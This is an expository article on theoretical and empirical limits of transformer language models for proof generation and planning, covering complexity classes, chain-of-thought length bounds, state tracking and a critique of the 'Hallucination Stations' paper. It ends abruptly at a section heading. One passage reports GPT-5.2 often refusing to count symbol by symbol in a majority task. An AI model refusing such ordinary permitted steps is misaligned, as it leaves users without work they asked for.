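# Formal limits on proof generation and planning by large language models

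## Proofs, plans and language models

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts well how existing text continues. People use these models to answer questions, write code and hold conversations. They also ask them for proofs, which are arguments that establish a mathematical statement, and plans, which are sequences of actions that lead from one situation to another. Both take many steps, and a single bad step can ruin the whole proof or plan. Both can also be checked strictly, often by machine, so researchers often use them to test how far language models can reason.

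In this research, a "limit" can be a theorem about the network's design, a constraint on every computer program, or a test score. The test scores have quickly become outdated. Telling these limits apart requires some vocabulary, starting with the terms for how a model produces text.

### From tokens to chains of thought

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, processes these tokens. An input layer turns each token into a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. A fixed number of further layers then update these lists. In each of these layers, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted sum of information from itself and the positions before it, and a small network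 then transforms the result at each position separately. The model uses the last list in the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer another.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token. To write a whole sentence, the program appends each new token to the text and runs the network again. The number of layers is the same whether the input is a short sum or a hundred-line puzzle, so a single pass has only a fixed number of stages in which one result can build on another, a limit that theorems about transformers rely on.

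A chain of thought is a way around this limit. The model writes intermediate text before its answer, and because every token goes back in as input, later passes can use what earlier ones produced. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before answering 408. Kolaitis and Sengupta treat the number of intermediate tokens as a resource that may grow with the length of the input.

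Early models wrote chains of thought when users asked for them. Reasoning models write long ones without being asked because developers have trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that receives a reward. The basic method uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing a chain of thought each time. The program marks the final answers, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, and in the simplest version nobody checks the model's reasoning either, so a muddled chain of thought that happens to reach the right answer receives the same reward as a sound one. That may be tolerable for sums, but it is a problem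 for proofs, where the reasoning itself has to be correct.

### Formal proofs, prose proofs and proof assistants

The strictest notion of proof goes back about a century to the mathematician David Hilbert. As Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, presents it, a formal proof is a list of formal statements. Each one must either be an axiom of logic or follow from two earlier entries, some statement X and the statement "X implies this one". The last entry is the theorem. Here is a complete formal proof that A implies A, with an arrow for "implies":

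1. A → ((A → A) → A), an axiom of the form X → (Y → X)
2. (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)), an axiom of the form (X → (Y → Z)) → ((X → Y) → (X → Z))
3. (A → (A → A)) → (A → A), from lines 1 and 2
4. A → (A → A), an axiom of the same form as line 1
5. A → A, from lines 4 and 3

Someone who doesn't know what A stands for could check this by matching symbols. It takes five lines to establish something no one would dispute, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted a paper in this style.

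Mathematicians publish their proofs in prose. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the work as finding an insight and then translating it into step-by-step deductions, but a prose proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in and relies on earlier results. On what philosophers call the Standard View, such a proof is correct if a competent person could in principle expand it into a formal one. *Epistemic Value of Proof* traces the dispute over that view back to Hilbert, Brouwer and Poincaré in the early twentieth century.

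When testing a language model, it matters a great deal who checks its proofs. Proofs written in prose need expert readers, who are slow and can be misled by fluent writing. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that AI-written arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

In Lean, the best-known proof assistant in this field, a person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a programming language, and the computer verifies every step, so trust in the author matters much less. Asterisk's *Automating Math* gives the example of the Polymath Project, an attempt at crowdsourced mathematics that human moderators had to manage and verify, a bottleneck that proof assistants remove.

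People still have to check that the coded statement matches the theorem its author had in mind, because the computer confirms only that the proof establishes the coded statement. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) ranks the danger of a mismatch above bugs in Lean itself. For example, if a slip in a definition means that no number meets the theorem's conditions, the coded statement holds trivially and Lean will accept a proof of it.

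### A truck from Paris to London

A planning task has four ingredients: the possible states of some small world, the actions that change them, a starting state and a goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, illustrate the idea with a delivery truck, and a slightly altered version will do here. A truck and a package are both in Paris. The goal is to have the package in London. The truck can be in either city and the package can be in Paris, in London or in the truck, which makes six states. There are three kinds of action:

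- **Load** requires the truck and the package to be in the same city, and puts the package in the truck.
- **Drive** moves the truck, with whatever it carries, to the other city.
- **Unload** requires the package to be in the truck, and leaves it in the city where the truck is.

The obvious plan is to load, drive and unload. Planning researchers write such tasks in PDDL, a standard formal language. One file defines the kinds of objects and actions, and a second lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

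A validator is a program that checks a plan by simulating its actions in order from the starting state. Before each action, it tests whether the action's requirements hold, and if they do, it updates the state. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds. The plan "drive, load, unload" fails at its second action because the truck is by then in London and the package is still in Paris. Both actions in "load, drive" are valid, but the plan fails the goal test because the package, though in London, is still in the truck.

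The plan "load, unload, load, drive, unload" is valid, although it wastes two actions. Satisficing planning allows any valid plan, while optimal planning requires a shortest plan, or one with the lowest total cost if actions have costs. Here the minimum is three actions, because the package has to get into the truck, the truck has to move and the package has to get out. This argument covers every possible plan, and a validator cannot supply it because it checks one plan at a time.

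Conventional planners search for plans systematically. Many are guaranteed to be sound, meaning that every plan they return is valid, and complete, meaning that they will find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models guarantee neither. Adding a validator ensures soundness by rejecting invalid plans, but it does not ensure completeness.

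### Why checking is usually easier than finding

Checking a plan takes work roughly in proportion to its length, because the validator visits only the states along that plan. The work of checking a formal proof also grows roughly in proportion to its length. Finding a plan or a proof means choosing among alternatives at every step, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each one. With ten cities, three trucks and ten packages, the delivery world has about 140 trillion states. An eleventh package adds only a line or two to the task file but multiplies the number of states by thirteen.

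A task with many states can still be easy. If all the cities are connected and fuel is unlimited, one truck can fetch the packages one at a time. That plan is simple to write, but finding the shortest plan is harder.

For some problems, nobody has found any such shortcut. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can quickly check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but no known method finds such a group significantly faster than trying every possible one. Finding proofs is a similar problem. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if every answer that is easy to check were also easy to find, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof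 is not too long.

The proviso about length matters because some planning tasks have only solutions that are too long to read in practice, let alone check.

### Growth, the worst case and the complexity ladder

Complexity theory defines "easy" and "hard" by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, written n. For an input of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, far more than any computer could carry out. Theorists call a method efficient if its running time is at most polynomial, meaning at most a constant times a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

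They also usually judge a method by its worst case, the hardest input of each size, which can mislead anyone who wants to know about ordinary inputs. Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that current tools solve many practical instances of theoretically hard problems, and he treats the hardness label as a reason to try other approaches rather than to give up. Another idealization is that input length can grow without limit, whereas every real model has a maximum.

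Four classes of problems come up often in work on language models, and all of them concern yes-or-no questions.

| Class | What it takes to solve the problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | A circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size, whose gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes | Are more than half of these n bits ones? |
| P | A program that runs in polynomial time | Is this plan valid? |
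| NP | A program that can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Does this network contain a group of k mutual friends? |
| PSPACE | A program that uses a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs | Does this planning task, with every possible action listed, have any valid plan? |

Each class contains the one above it. TC0 lies inside P because a program can evaluate a circuit gate by gate. This assumes, as is standard here, that a simple program can generate the circuit for each input size. P lies inside NP because a program that solves a problem can ignore any proposed solution. NP lies inside PSPACE because a program can try all candidate solutions in turn, reusing the same memory.

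Nearly every expert believes that TC0, P, NP and PSPACE are all different, but this is mostly unproven. Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether TC0 equals P as an open question, even though TC0 circuits are so shallow. P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote about it, and no one has separated NP from PSPACE. Theorists have proved that TC0 differs from PSPACE, because every problem in TC0 needs only a logarithmic amount of memory, and a theorem from the 1960s shows that polynomial memory solves strictly more. So TC0 must differ from P, P from NP, or NP from PSPACE, but nobody knows which of these is true. Many claims about what transformers cannot do therefore carry a condition, such as "unless TC0 equals P".

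In November 2026, Anthropic published a Lean-verified proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof does not separate any of the ordinary complexity classes. Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP itself might be proved. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, while Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels that one "is not far".

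The other result concerns 3-SAT, the standard example of a hardest problem in NP. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables each. Many earlier papers assumed that solving it must take time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. An OpenAI proof refuted that assumption in October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains the new algorithm, whose running time has an exponent proportional to n log log n/√(log n). This exponent grows a little more slowly than n, but the running time still outgrows every polynomial. Statements that the hardest problems in NP "take exponential time" are therefore out of date, even if P ≠ NP.

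### Four questions that look like one

"Can language models plan?" and "Can they prove theorems?" each bundle together four questions.

One question is whether any program could do the task with the time and memory available. The answer comes from computability and complexity theory, and it applies to language models as much as to conventional planners.

Another question is what a transformer can express, meaning whether some setting of its weights solves the problem, even if no one could find that setting. The answer depends on how much chain of thought the model may write. Theorists study this mathematically and need no trained model.

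Even if some setting of a model's weights would let it plan deliveries for any number of packages, training may not find that setting. Training on tasks with three packages may instead produce a shortcut that fails with thirty. Controlled training experiments are the way to find out which of these happens.

The last issue is reliability, or how often a particular trained model produces a correct result. A model can learn the correct procedure and still make occasional mistakes. If it gets each step right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes a thousand-step plan correctly only about 37% of the time.

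No transformer can do what is impossible for every program, and no amount of training can produce what no setting of the weights can achieve. A low test score does not establish such a limit, because another transformer may do better. Corrêa and colleagues gave 360 planning tasks to successive OpenAI models, with one attempt per task. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. All three are transformers, so GPT-3.5's score of zero did not reflect a limit on transformers in general, though part of the rise may come from the long chains of thought that GPT-5 writes, which amount to more computation per answer.

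## Theorems on what a transformer can compute

Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, theorists can prove limits on what a single forward pass can compute, whatever the weights. Most of these limits disappear when the model can write intermediate text and read it back, and theorists then study how much text the model has to write.

### Why one forward pass stays inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. Their proof assumes that the network has a fixed number of layers and that, for an input of n tokens, each number inside it has at most c log n bits, for some constant c. That is just enough to store a position in the input, which takes log₂ n bits, so one part of the network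 can point to another.

The argument replaces the network with a circuit, part by part, and keeps track of the depth:

1. The input layer turns each token into a short list of numbers. The list depends only on the token and its position, so a circuit of constant depth can produce the lists for all positions at once.
2. To get attention scores, a layer multiplies and adds a few numbers for every pair of positions. There are at most n² pairs, and the circuit handles them side by side, again in constant depth.
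3. Attention then gives each position a weighted sum over as many as n positions. This is the hard step, and it needs majority gates.
4. The small network at each position does arithmetic on a few numbers, which takes constant depth.
5. Every further layer repeats steps 2 to 4. If one layer takes depth D, then L layers take depth of about L × D, and n appears nowhere in that product.

Adding n numbers one at a time takes n stages, and adding them in pairs takes about log n, but majority gates can do it in a constant number of stages. A majority gate with some of its inputs fixed at 0 or 1 can test whether at least k of the other inputs are 1, for any k. A row of n such gates, one for each k, gives the number of inputs that are 1. To add whole numbers this way, the circuit first rewrites each one as a tally, with five 1s for the number 5. A number with c log n bits is never larger than n^c,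 so the tallies fit in a circuit of polynomial size. The fractions and exponentials in real attention are harder to handle but also need only a constant number of stages.

The majority gates are needed because attention averages over many positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a transformer whose attention picks out a single position stays inside AC0, the smaller class whose circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute a majority.

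Earlier bounds of this kind allowed an unrelated circuit for each input length, and such collections of circuits can solve some problems that no program can. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that one simple program can generate all the circuits their bound uses, so the bound can be compared with P, NP and other standard complexity classes.

Most of the consequences depend on unproven assumptions. If TC0 is smaller than P, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. If TC0 is smaller than NP, none can decide in one pass whether an arbitrary logical formula is satisfiable. The consequence for planning needs no such assumption. Deciding whether a planning task has a valid plan is as hard as anything in PSPACE, and TC0 is provably smaller than PSPACE. So no transformer of this kind can decide in one pass, for every planning task, whether a valid plan exists.

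Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their results concern exact solutions and apply only to sufficiently large inputs, so a given network may handle all the small ones. Their setup also excludes models that read their own output, as every chatbot does.

### Five cups and n swaps

Put five cups in a row with a ball under one of them, swap pairs of cups n times, and ask where the ball is. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use this kind of puzzle as their standard example of a task that defeats a single pass. Here are cups A to E, with the ball under A, through four swaps of positions:

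| Swap | Positions 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 4 | D E C B A |
| 3 and 5 | D E A B C |

The ball ends up in position 3. Working down the table takes one stage per swap, so a network with a fixed number of layers has too few stages when n is large enough.

A network could solve the puzzle faster by merging the swaps in neighboring pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, since two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the five positions. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. It places the puzzle in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size whose gates have two inputs and whose depth grows like log n. NC1 contains TC0 and lies inside P. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, though, while a transformer's number of layers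 is fixed.

With two cups, a constant-depth shortcut is to count the swaps and check whether the total is odd. Three and four cups also have constant-depth shortcuts, though more intricate ones. No constant-depth shortcut is known for five or more. A theorem that David Barrington published in 1989 implies that every problem in NC1 translates into a five-cup problem, so a constant-depth method for five cups would give one for all of NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists doubt that they are, but nobody has ruled it out.

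Text that describes things changing places has the same structure. Merrill and colleagues find it in chess games recorded as pairs of squares, in programs that swap variables and in stories where people trade coins. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses rearrangements to study state tracking in general, because any other tracking task in the same family can be converted into one that rearranges five objects. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the result to video, where following five or more objects from frame to frame is as hard as tracking them through written swaps.

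If the model writes one line per swap, as in the table, each line depends only on the previous line and one swap from the prompt. Five cups have 120 possible orders and there are 10 possible swaps, so a lookup table with 1,200 entries covers every case, and a small network can store it. The model also has to find the right swap in the prompt, which attention can do. The same weights work for ten swaps or ten million, provided the model writes a line for each.

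Merrill and colleagues proved that the common versions of state-space models such as Mamba also stay inside TC0, although these models carry a running memory from token to token and so look better suited to tracking. In their experiments, neither these models nor transformers learned to compose rearrangements with a fixed number of layers as sequences grew. A recurrent network, an older design that updates its memory one token at a time, did so with one layer, but it trains more slowly because it cannot process all positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as parallel as the transformer has similar limits.

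### What each length of chain adds

How much a chain of thought helps depends on how its length grows with the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves most of the results in this table. L is the class of problems that a program can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory.

| Chain length for an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve | Example |
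|---|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC0 | Is the number of ones odd? |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L | No known problem that needs it |
| Proportional to n | Anything a simple machine does in about n steps, and nothing that needs much more than n² | Five cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Systems of linear equations |
| Unlimited | Anything a program can compute | Running any given program until it halts |

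The upper limits come from the time it takes to run a transformer. Generating t tokens after an input of n tokens takes time proportional to n² + t², apart from logarithmic factors, because the model attends to all earlier tokens when it generates each new one. If t is polynomial in n, so is the total time, and the model can solve only problems in P.

Very short chains add almost no computational power. A chain of log n tokens from a fixed vocabulary can take only polynomially many forms, so a circuit could test them all in parallel. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a sharper result than the one in the table, namely that a transformer with logarithmic precision and chains of this length remains inside TC0.

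The proof of equality with P assumes a somewhat idealized network. Each attention head spreads its weight evenly over the highest-scoring positions and gives the rest none. Each position attends to earlier ones but not itself, and each layer may select part of its list of numbers before rescaling it. Merrill and Sabharwal need these assumptions to show what transformers can do, but the limits they prove hold either way. For unlimited chains, Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary attention with logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Several earlier proofs needed numbers of arbitrary precision.

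Developers often sample a model repeatedly and take the most common answer, which costs less per token than generating one long chain of thought and runs in parallel. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on the task of deciding which of two points in a network is connected to a given starting point. One chain of polynomial length solves the task. Assuming that some problem in L lies outside TC0, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length has a worst-case accuracy near 50%. Each short chain amounts to a circuit of fixed depth, and the vote adds one more layer of majority gates, so the whole procedure is still a circuit of fixed depth.

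### How written tokens replace a tape

A Turing machine has a finite list of internal states and a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. A head sits over one cell. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in that cell. That symbol and the current state determine which symbol the machine writes there, whether the head moves left or right, and which state the machine enters next. A transformer has no tape, and its weights do not change while it answers, but it can read the text it has already written.

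In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction the transformer writes one token per machine step. The token records what changed: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Nothing ever lists the full contents of the tape. Suppose a machine with a blank work tape starts at cell 0:

| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | right |
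| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |

To carry out step 4, the model has to determine which symbol is under the head. It adds up the moves, +1 +1 −1, and finds the head at cell 1. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was at cell 1, which is step 2, and reads the symbol written then, a 0. If the head had never visited the cell, the cell would still be blank. The last token contains the current state, so the model has everything it needs to write the next token.

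Attention computes averages rather than sums, so after i tokens the model gets the tape head's position divided by i. Two visits to cell 1 at different times therefore show up as different fractions, such as 1/4 and 1/9. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with the layer-norm hash. For position p at time i, the network forms the list (p/i, 1/i, −p/i, −1/i) and scales it to length 1. The scaling cancels i, so the result depends only on p. The dot product of two such lists is 1 if the positions match and less than 1 if they do not. Attention can therefore find the matching visits, and an extra term makes it favor the latest.

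This generality requires one token per machine step, and Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to take too much computation in practice. Their theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

### How many steps a chain needs

One token per machine step is enough to simulate the machine, but a forward pass performs far more computation than one machine step, so a shorter chain might also be enough. Ruling that out is difficult, and the known proofs that do so use simplified models of attention.

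Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, assume that each attention head picks the single position with the highest score. In that model they proved the following:

- Deciding whether a string of N bits has an odd number of ones, the parity problem, takes a chain at least proportional to N. Writing down the running parity after each bit achieves this.
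- Finding the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers also takes at least on the order of N steps. A method based on the Fourier transform writes out the whole product in about N log N steps, while the method taught in school takes N².
- In a directed acyclic graph, which is a network of one-way links without loops, deciding whether one node can be reached from another takes at least on the order of |E| log |V| steps, where |E| is the number of links and |V| the number of nodes. A systematic search from the starting node achieves this bound.

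In the proof for parity, an adversary fixes some of the input bits so that every attention head attends to them. Each number inside the network then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain of thought is short compared with the input, the adversary can fix a few more bits to determine every token of the chain and the answer, while most of the input is still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the answer must be wrong for some inputs.

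Amiri and colleagues also proved that if the chain is only filler, one meaningless symbol repeated, its length for parity has to grow faster than any polynomial. They then trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when the chain recorded every running parity, or about every second or third one, and failed when it skipped more.

These bounds do not apply to every kind of attention. A network that averages over positions can count ones, and parity is in TC0, so in principle such a network could compute parity in a single pass. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of attention allows much shorter chains that a transformer could also learn.

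*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) models a transformer as having limited bandwidth. Wherever the text is cut, information from before the cut can affect the next token in only two ways: through a summary of a fixed number of bits, prepared without knowledge of what comes after the cut, and through attention to a fixed number of individual tokens. The paper proves that, under this restriction, three tasks need a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros; finding two numbers in a list that, added to the last number, give a multiple of a given m; and deciding whether one node in a directed graph can be reached from another.

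The proof constructs more beginnings of a text than the summary can distinguish, so two must produce the same summary. It also adds decoy tokens that absorb the attention. The model then receives identical information in two cases with different correct answers, so it writes the same chain in both and gets one wrong.

The required chain length depends heavily on which of the two simplifications is used. Parity needs a long chain under hard attention but none under the bandwidth limit, where one bit of summary (odd or even so far) is enough. Deciding which symbol is in the majority needs a long chain under the bandwidth limit, although a TC0 circuit can do it with a single gate. These theorems describe different bottlenecks, and none gives the number of tokens that a real model needs.

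Measurements on real models fit the linear pattern. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, on all three tasks with size parameters from 5 to 101. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as size increased. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and matching tasks, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%. When GPT-5.2 had to reason in visible text of at most 50 or 100 words, its accuracy fell on the larger matching and reachability tasks, but 200 words were enough even at size 101. Visible text helped little on majority, because the model often refused to count symbol by symbol or skipped to a wrong total.

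### Erasing the chain

A theorem about the hardest inputs leaves open the possibility that a single pass might fail only on rare, contrived sequences and do well on nearly all others. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) rules this out for one version of the cup puzzle, assuming a slightly strengthened form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on randomly drawn inputs. Its main test case uses A5, the set of 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The model receives n of these rearrangements and has to name their combined effect. The ceiling for this task is at most 1/60, the accuracy of blind guessing, plus a term that vanishes as n grows.

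A solver can disguise any hard sequence of rearrangements as a random one. Between each pair of neighbors, it inserts a random rearrangement followed by its reverse. These cancel, so the combined effect stays the same. The solver then merges each inserted rearrangement into the original one beside it, and merges one more random rearrangement into each end of the sequence. The new sequence is completely random, but the solver can convert its answer back into the original one because it knows what it added at the ends. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random sequences, the solver could run it on many disguised copies of a hard sequence and infer the correct answer from the results. A somewhat larger circuit, still of fixed depth, could then solve every sequence.

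He and colleagues' ceiling also applies when a finished chain is replaced with text that does not depend on it, such as dots or a restatement of the question, because the answer then comes from a fixed number of passes. The same reasoning shows that if a model exceeds the ceiling, no shallow computation could have written its chains, even approximately. Because the model produces its answer in one pass after the chain ends, a shallow circuit must be able to compute the answer from the finished chain.

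He and colleagues then trained small transformers on A5. With a chain that recorded the running result after each rearrangement, four-layer models were right every time at every length tested, up to 128. When the chain was erased, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers also depended on their chains, scoring 71% to 80% with them and 1.4% to 1.9% without.

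Models trained to answer without a chain of thought could follow only the beginning of a sequence. Models with two layers tracked about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110, close to the length of the longest inputs in the experiment. The figures for two and four layers look much like what pairwise merging would produce, where each additional layer doubles the number of rearrangements a model can track.

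In another experiment, the chain recorded only every k-th result, and every model trained this way did no better than guessing. Combining two rearrangements per step requires a larger lookup table, but its size is still fixed, so suitable weights exist for a chain half as long, although training did not find them.

The tests on full-size open models are harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B scored 62% on a verbal version of the A5 puzzle with sequences of four rearrangements, and 29% with sequences of eight. When filler replaced the chain of thought, no Qwen3 model scored above 3%. But the models did just as badly without a chain on two related puzzles that a shallow circuit can solve, so the drop is weak evidence about how serial the A5 puzzle is. A reasoning model that has always relied on a chain may just be bad at answering without one.

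The theorem also predicts no particular drop on mathematics benchmarks, because nobody knows the ceiling of these tests. Erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a collection of competition-style problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, an American olympiad qualifier. The shuffling results are more informative. Putting the sentences of a chain in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while scrambling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. This fits the claim that the last pass mostly looks up an answer already in the chain.

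### How far deployed models are from these assumptions

Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, commonly 16 or 32, however long the input. Strictly, this makes them weaker than the theorems assume. A single pass with constant precision stays inside AC0, so it cannot compute parity on long inputs, and this result does not depend on any unproven conjecture. The difference is small at realistic sizes because a position in a million-token text takes only 20 bits to write down, so logarithmic precision describes today's models fairly well.

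Deployed models use "soft" attention, which gives every position some weight. The TC0 bound covers soft attention, but the lower bounds of Amiri and colleagues do not. The exact match with P relies on attention that splits its weight evenly among the top-scoring positions.

The assumption of unlimited input length matters most. For inputs that fit in a model's context window, the most text it can process at once, a large enough circuit could store all the answers. The TC0 bound therefore never shows that a particular model must fail on a particular input. For the five cups, the bound might matter only for very long sequences of swaps, because a 60-layer model that merged neighboring swaps in every layer could handle more of them than any context window holds. No such logarithmic shortcut is known for the hardest problems in P, such as systems of linear equations, so a fixed number of layers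 should become too few at much shorter input lengths.

The context window also limits the positive results, because a chain of thought has to fit inside it. No deployed model on its own can therefore simulate a Turing machine for an unlimited time. Software that lets a model save notes to files and read them back relaxes this limit.

### Testing "Hallucination Stations"

The best-known claim of a mathematical limit on AI agents comes from *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025), a short paper that argues from the number of operations a model performs and makes little use of the theory above. Wired featured the paper, and Futurism then covered it in Landymore's article *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

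According to their theorem, a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" when a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity "O(n³) or higher", where n is smaller than N. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task. A transformer performs about N² × d operations on N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers for each token. The proof combines this with the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result that some problems solvable in a larger amount of time cannot be solved in a smaller one. As an illustration, they report that the small open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 floating-point operations on a 17-token prompt, whatever the prompt's content.

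That figure covers one forward pass. It comes to 6.4 billion operations per input token, or about two for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights, which is what a single pass requires. That pass produces only the first token of the answer. Sikka and Sikka describe each output token as the result of its own N² × d calculation, but their theorem treats that amount as the limit for the whole response. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, it performs more than 6 trillion further operations, about sixty times their figure. Total computation grows with the length of the output, so the length of the prompt alone does not limit it.

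Tomlinson and colleagues give a sound version of the argument. If every algorithm for a problem needs at least t(n) steps and a forward pass takes about n², then the chain of thought must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens, because otherwise running the transformer would be a faster algorithm. For a problem that needs n³ steps, this means at least n tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's work on chains of thought gives a tighter estimate of total time, about n² + k² for k tokens, which raises the minimum to about n^1.5. Either way, the model must write at length. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of Turing machines also shows that some transformer can use n³ tokens to solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in n³ steps, which contradicts the theorem as Sikka and Sikka state it.

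Their examples also have problems. One example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method. But a prompt that lists both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so by their own formula even one pass performs more than 4n⁴ operations. Another example is counting the k-token sentences that can be formed from n given tokens. The answer is n^k, which can be found without listing the sentences, but they say a model cannot answer the question because listing them takes too long.

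Counting operations also misses the limit that theorists have found. Tracking five cups through n swaps takes only n table lookups, far fewer operations than a single pass over the same prompt performs. But if TC0 and NC1 differ, a single pass fails for large enough n because the layers cannot perform enough operations in sequence.

Sikka and Sikka draw a corollary from the theorem that if a task is too complex for one agent, another agent cannot verify the result. Checking is hard for some tasks. Confirming that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest possible means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, if one rules out cleverer methods, as they do. But checking a plan or a formal proof takes little computation, however hard it was to find.

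The paper also considers reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. It suggests that "intuitively" they do not escape the limit, but leaves a rigorous analysis for later. One reason it gives is that the basic operation still has the same complexity. That is true of each token, but it does not limit what many tokens can achieve together. In the cups puzzle, each line of the written solution is easy, and n lines solve a puzzle that one pass probably cannot. The paper grants that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". A chain of thought and an agent both call one model many times, with each call building on the last.

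They also argue, more convincingly, that many complex tasks require far more reasoning tokens than a model can use. In Tomlinson and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a budget of at most 32,768 thinking tokens. At one token per machine step, that covers a computation of n³ steps only up to n = 32. A forward pass can do much more than one machine step, so a well-designed chain of thought should handle larger n, and a larger budget or a call to an ordinary program would extend the range further. This is a limit on resources, and it changes from one model to the next. It becomes insurmountable only for tasks whose step count grows exponentially, which are infeasible for every other program as well.

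## How hard it is for any program to find plans and proofs

Some tasks have short descriptions but only very long solutions. In one puzzle, a row of switches starts with all of them off. Switch 1 works at any time, and every other switch works only while the one before it is on and all the switches before that one are off. The goal is to have the last switch on and the rest off. With three switches, the shortest plan is to flip 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1. Each extra switch doubles the length of the plan and adds one flip, so n switches take 2ⁿ − 1 flips. A description of the task with 60 switches fits on a few pages, but a machine that made a billion flips per second would need about 36 years to carry out the plan.

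### Why planning is PSPACE-complete

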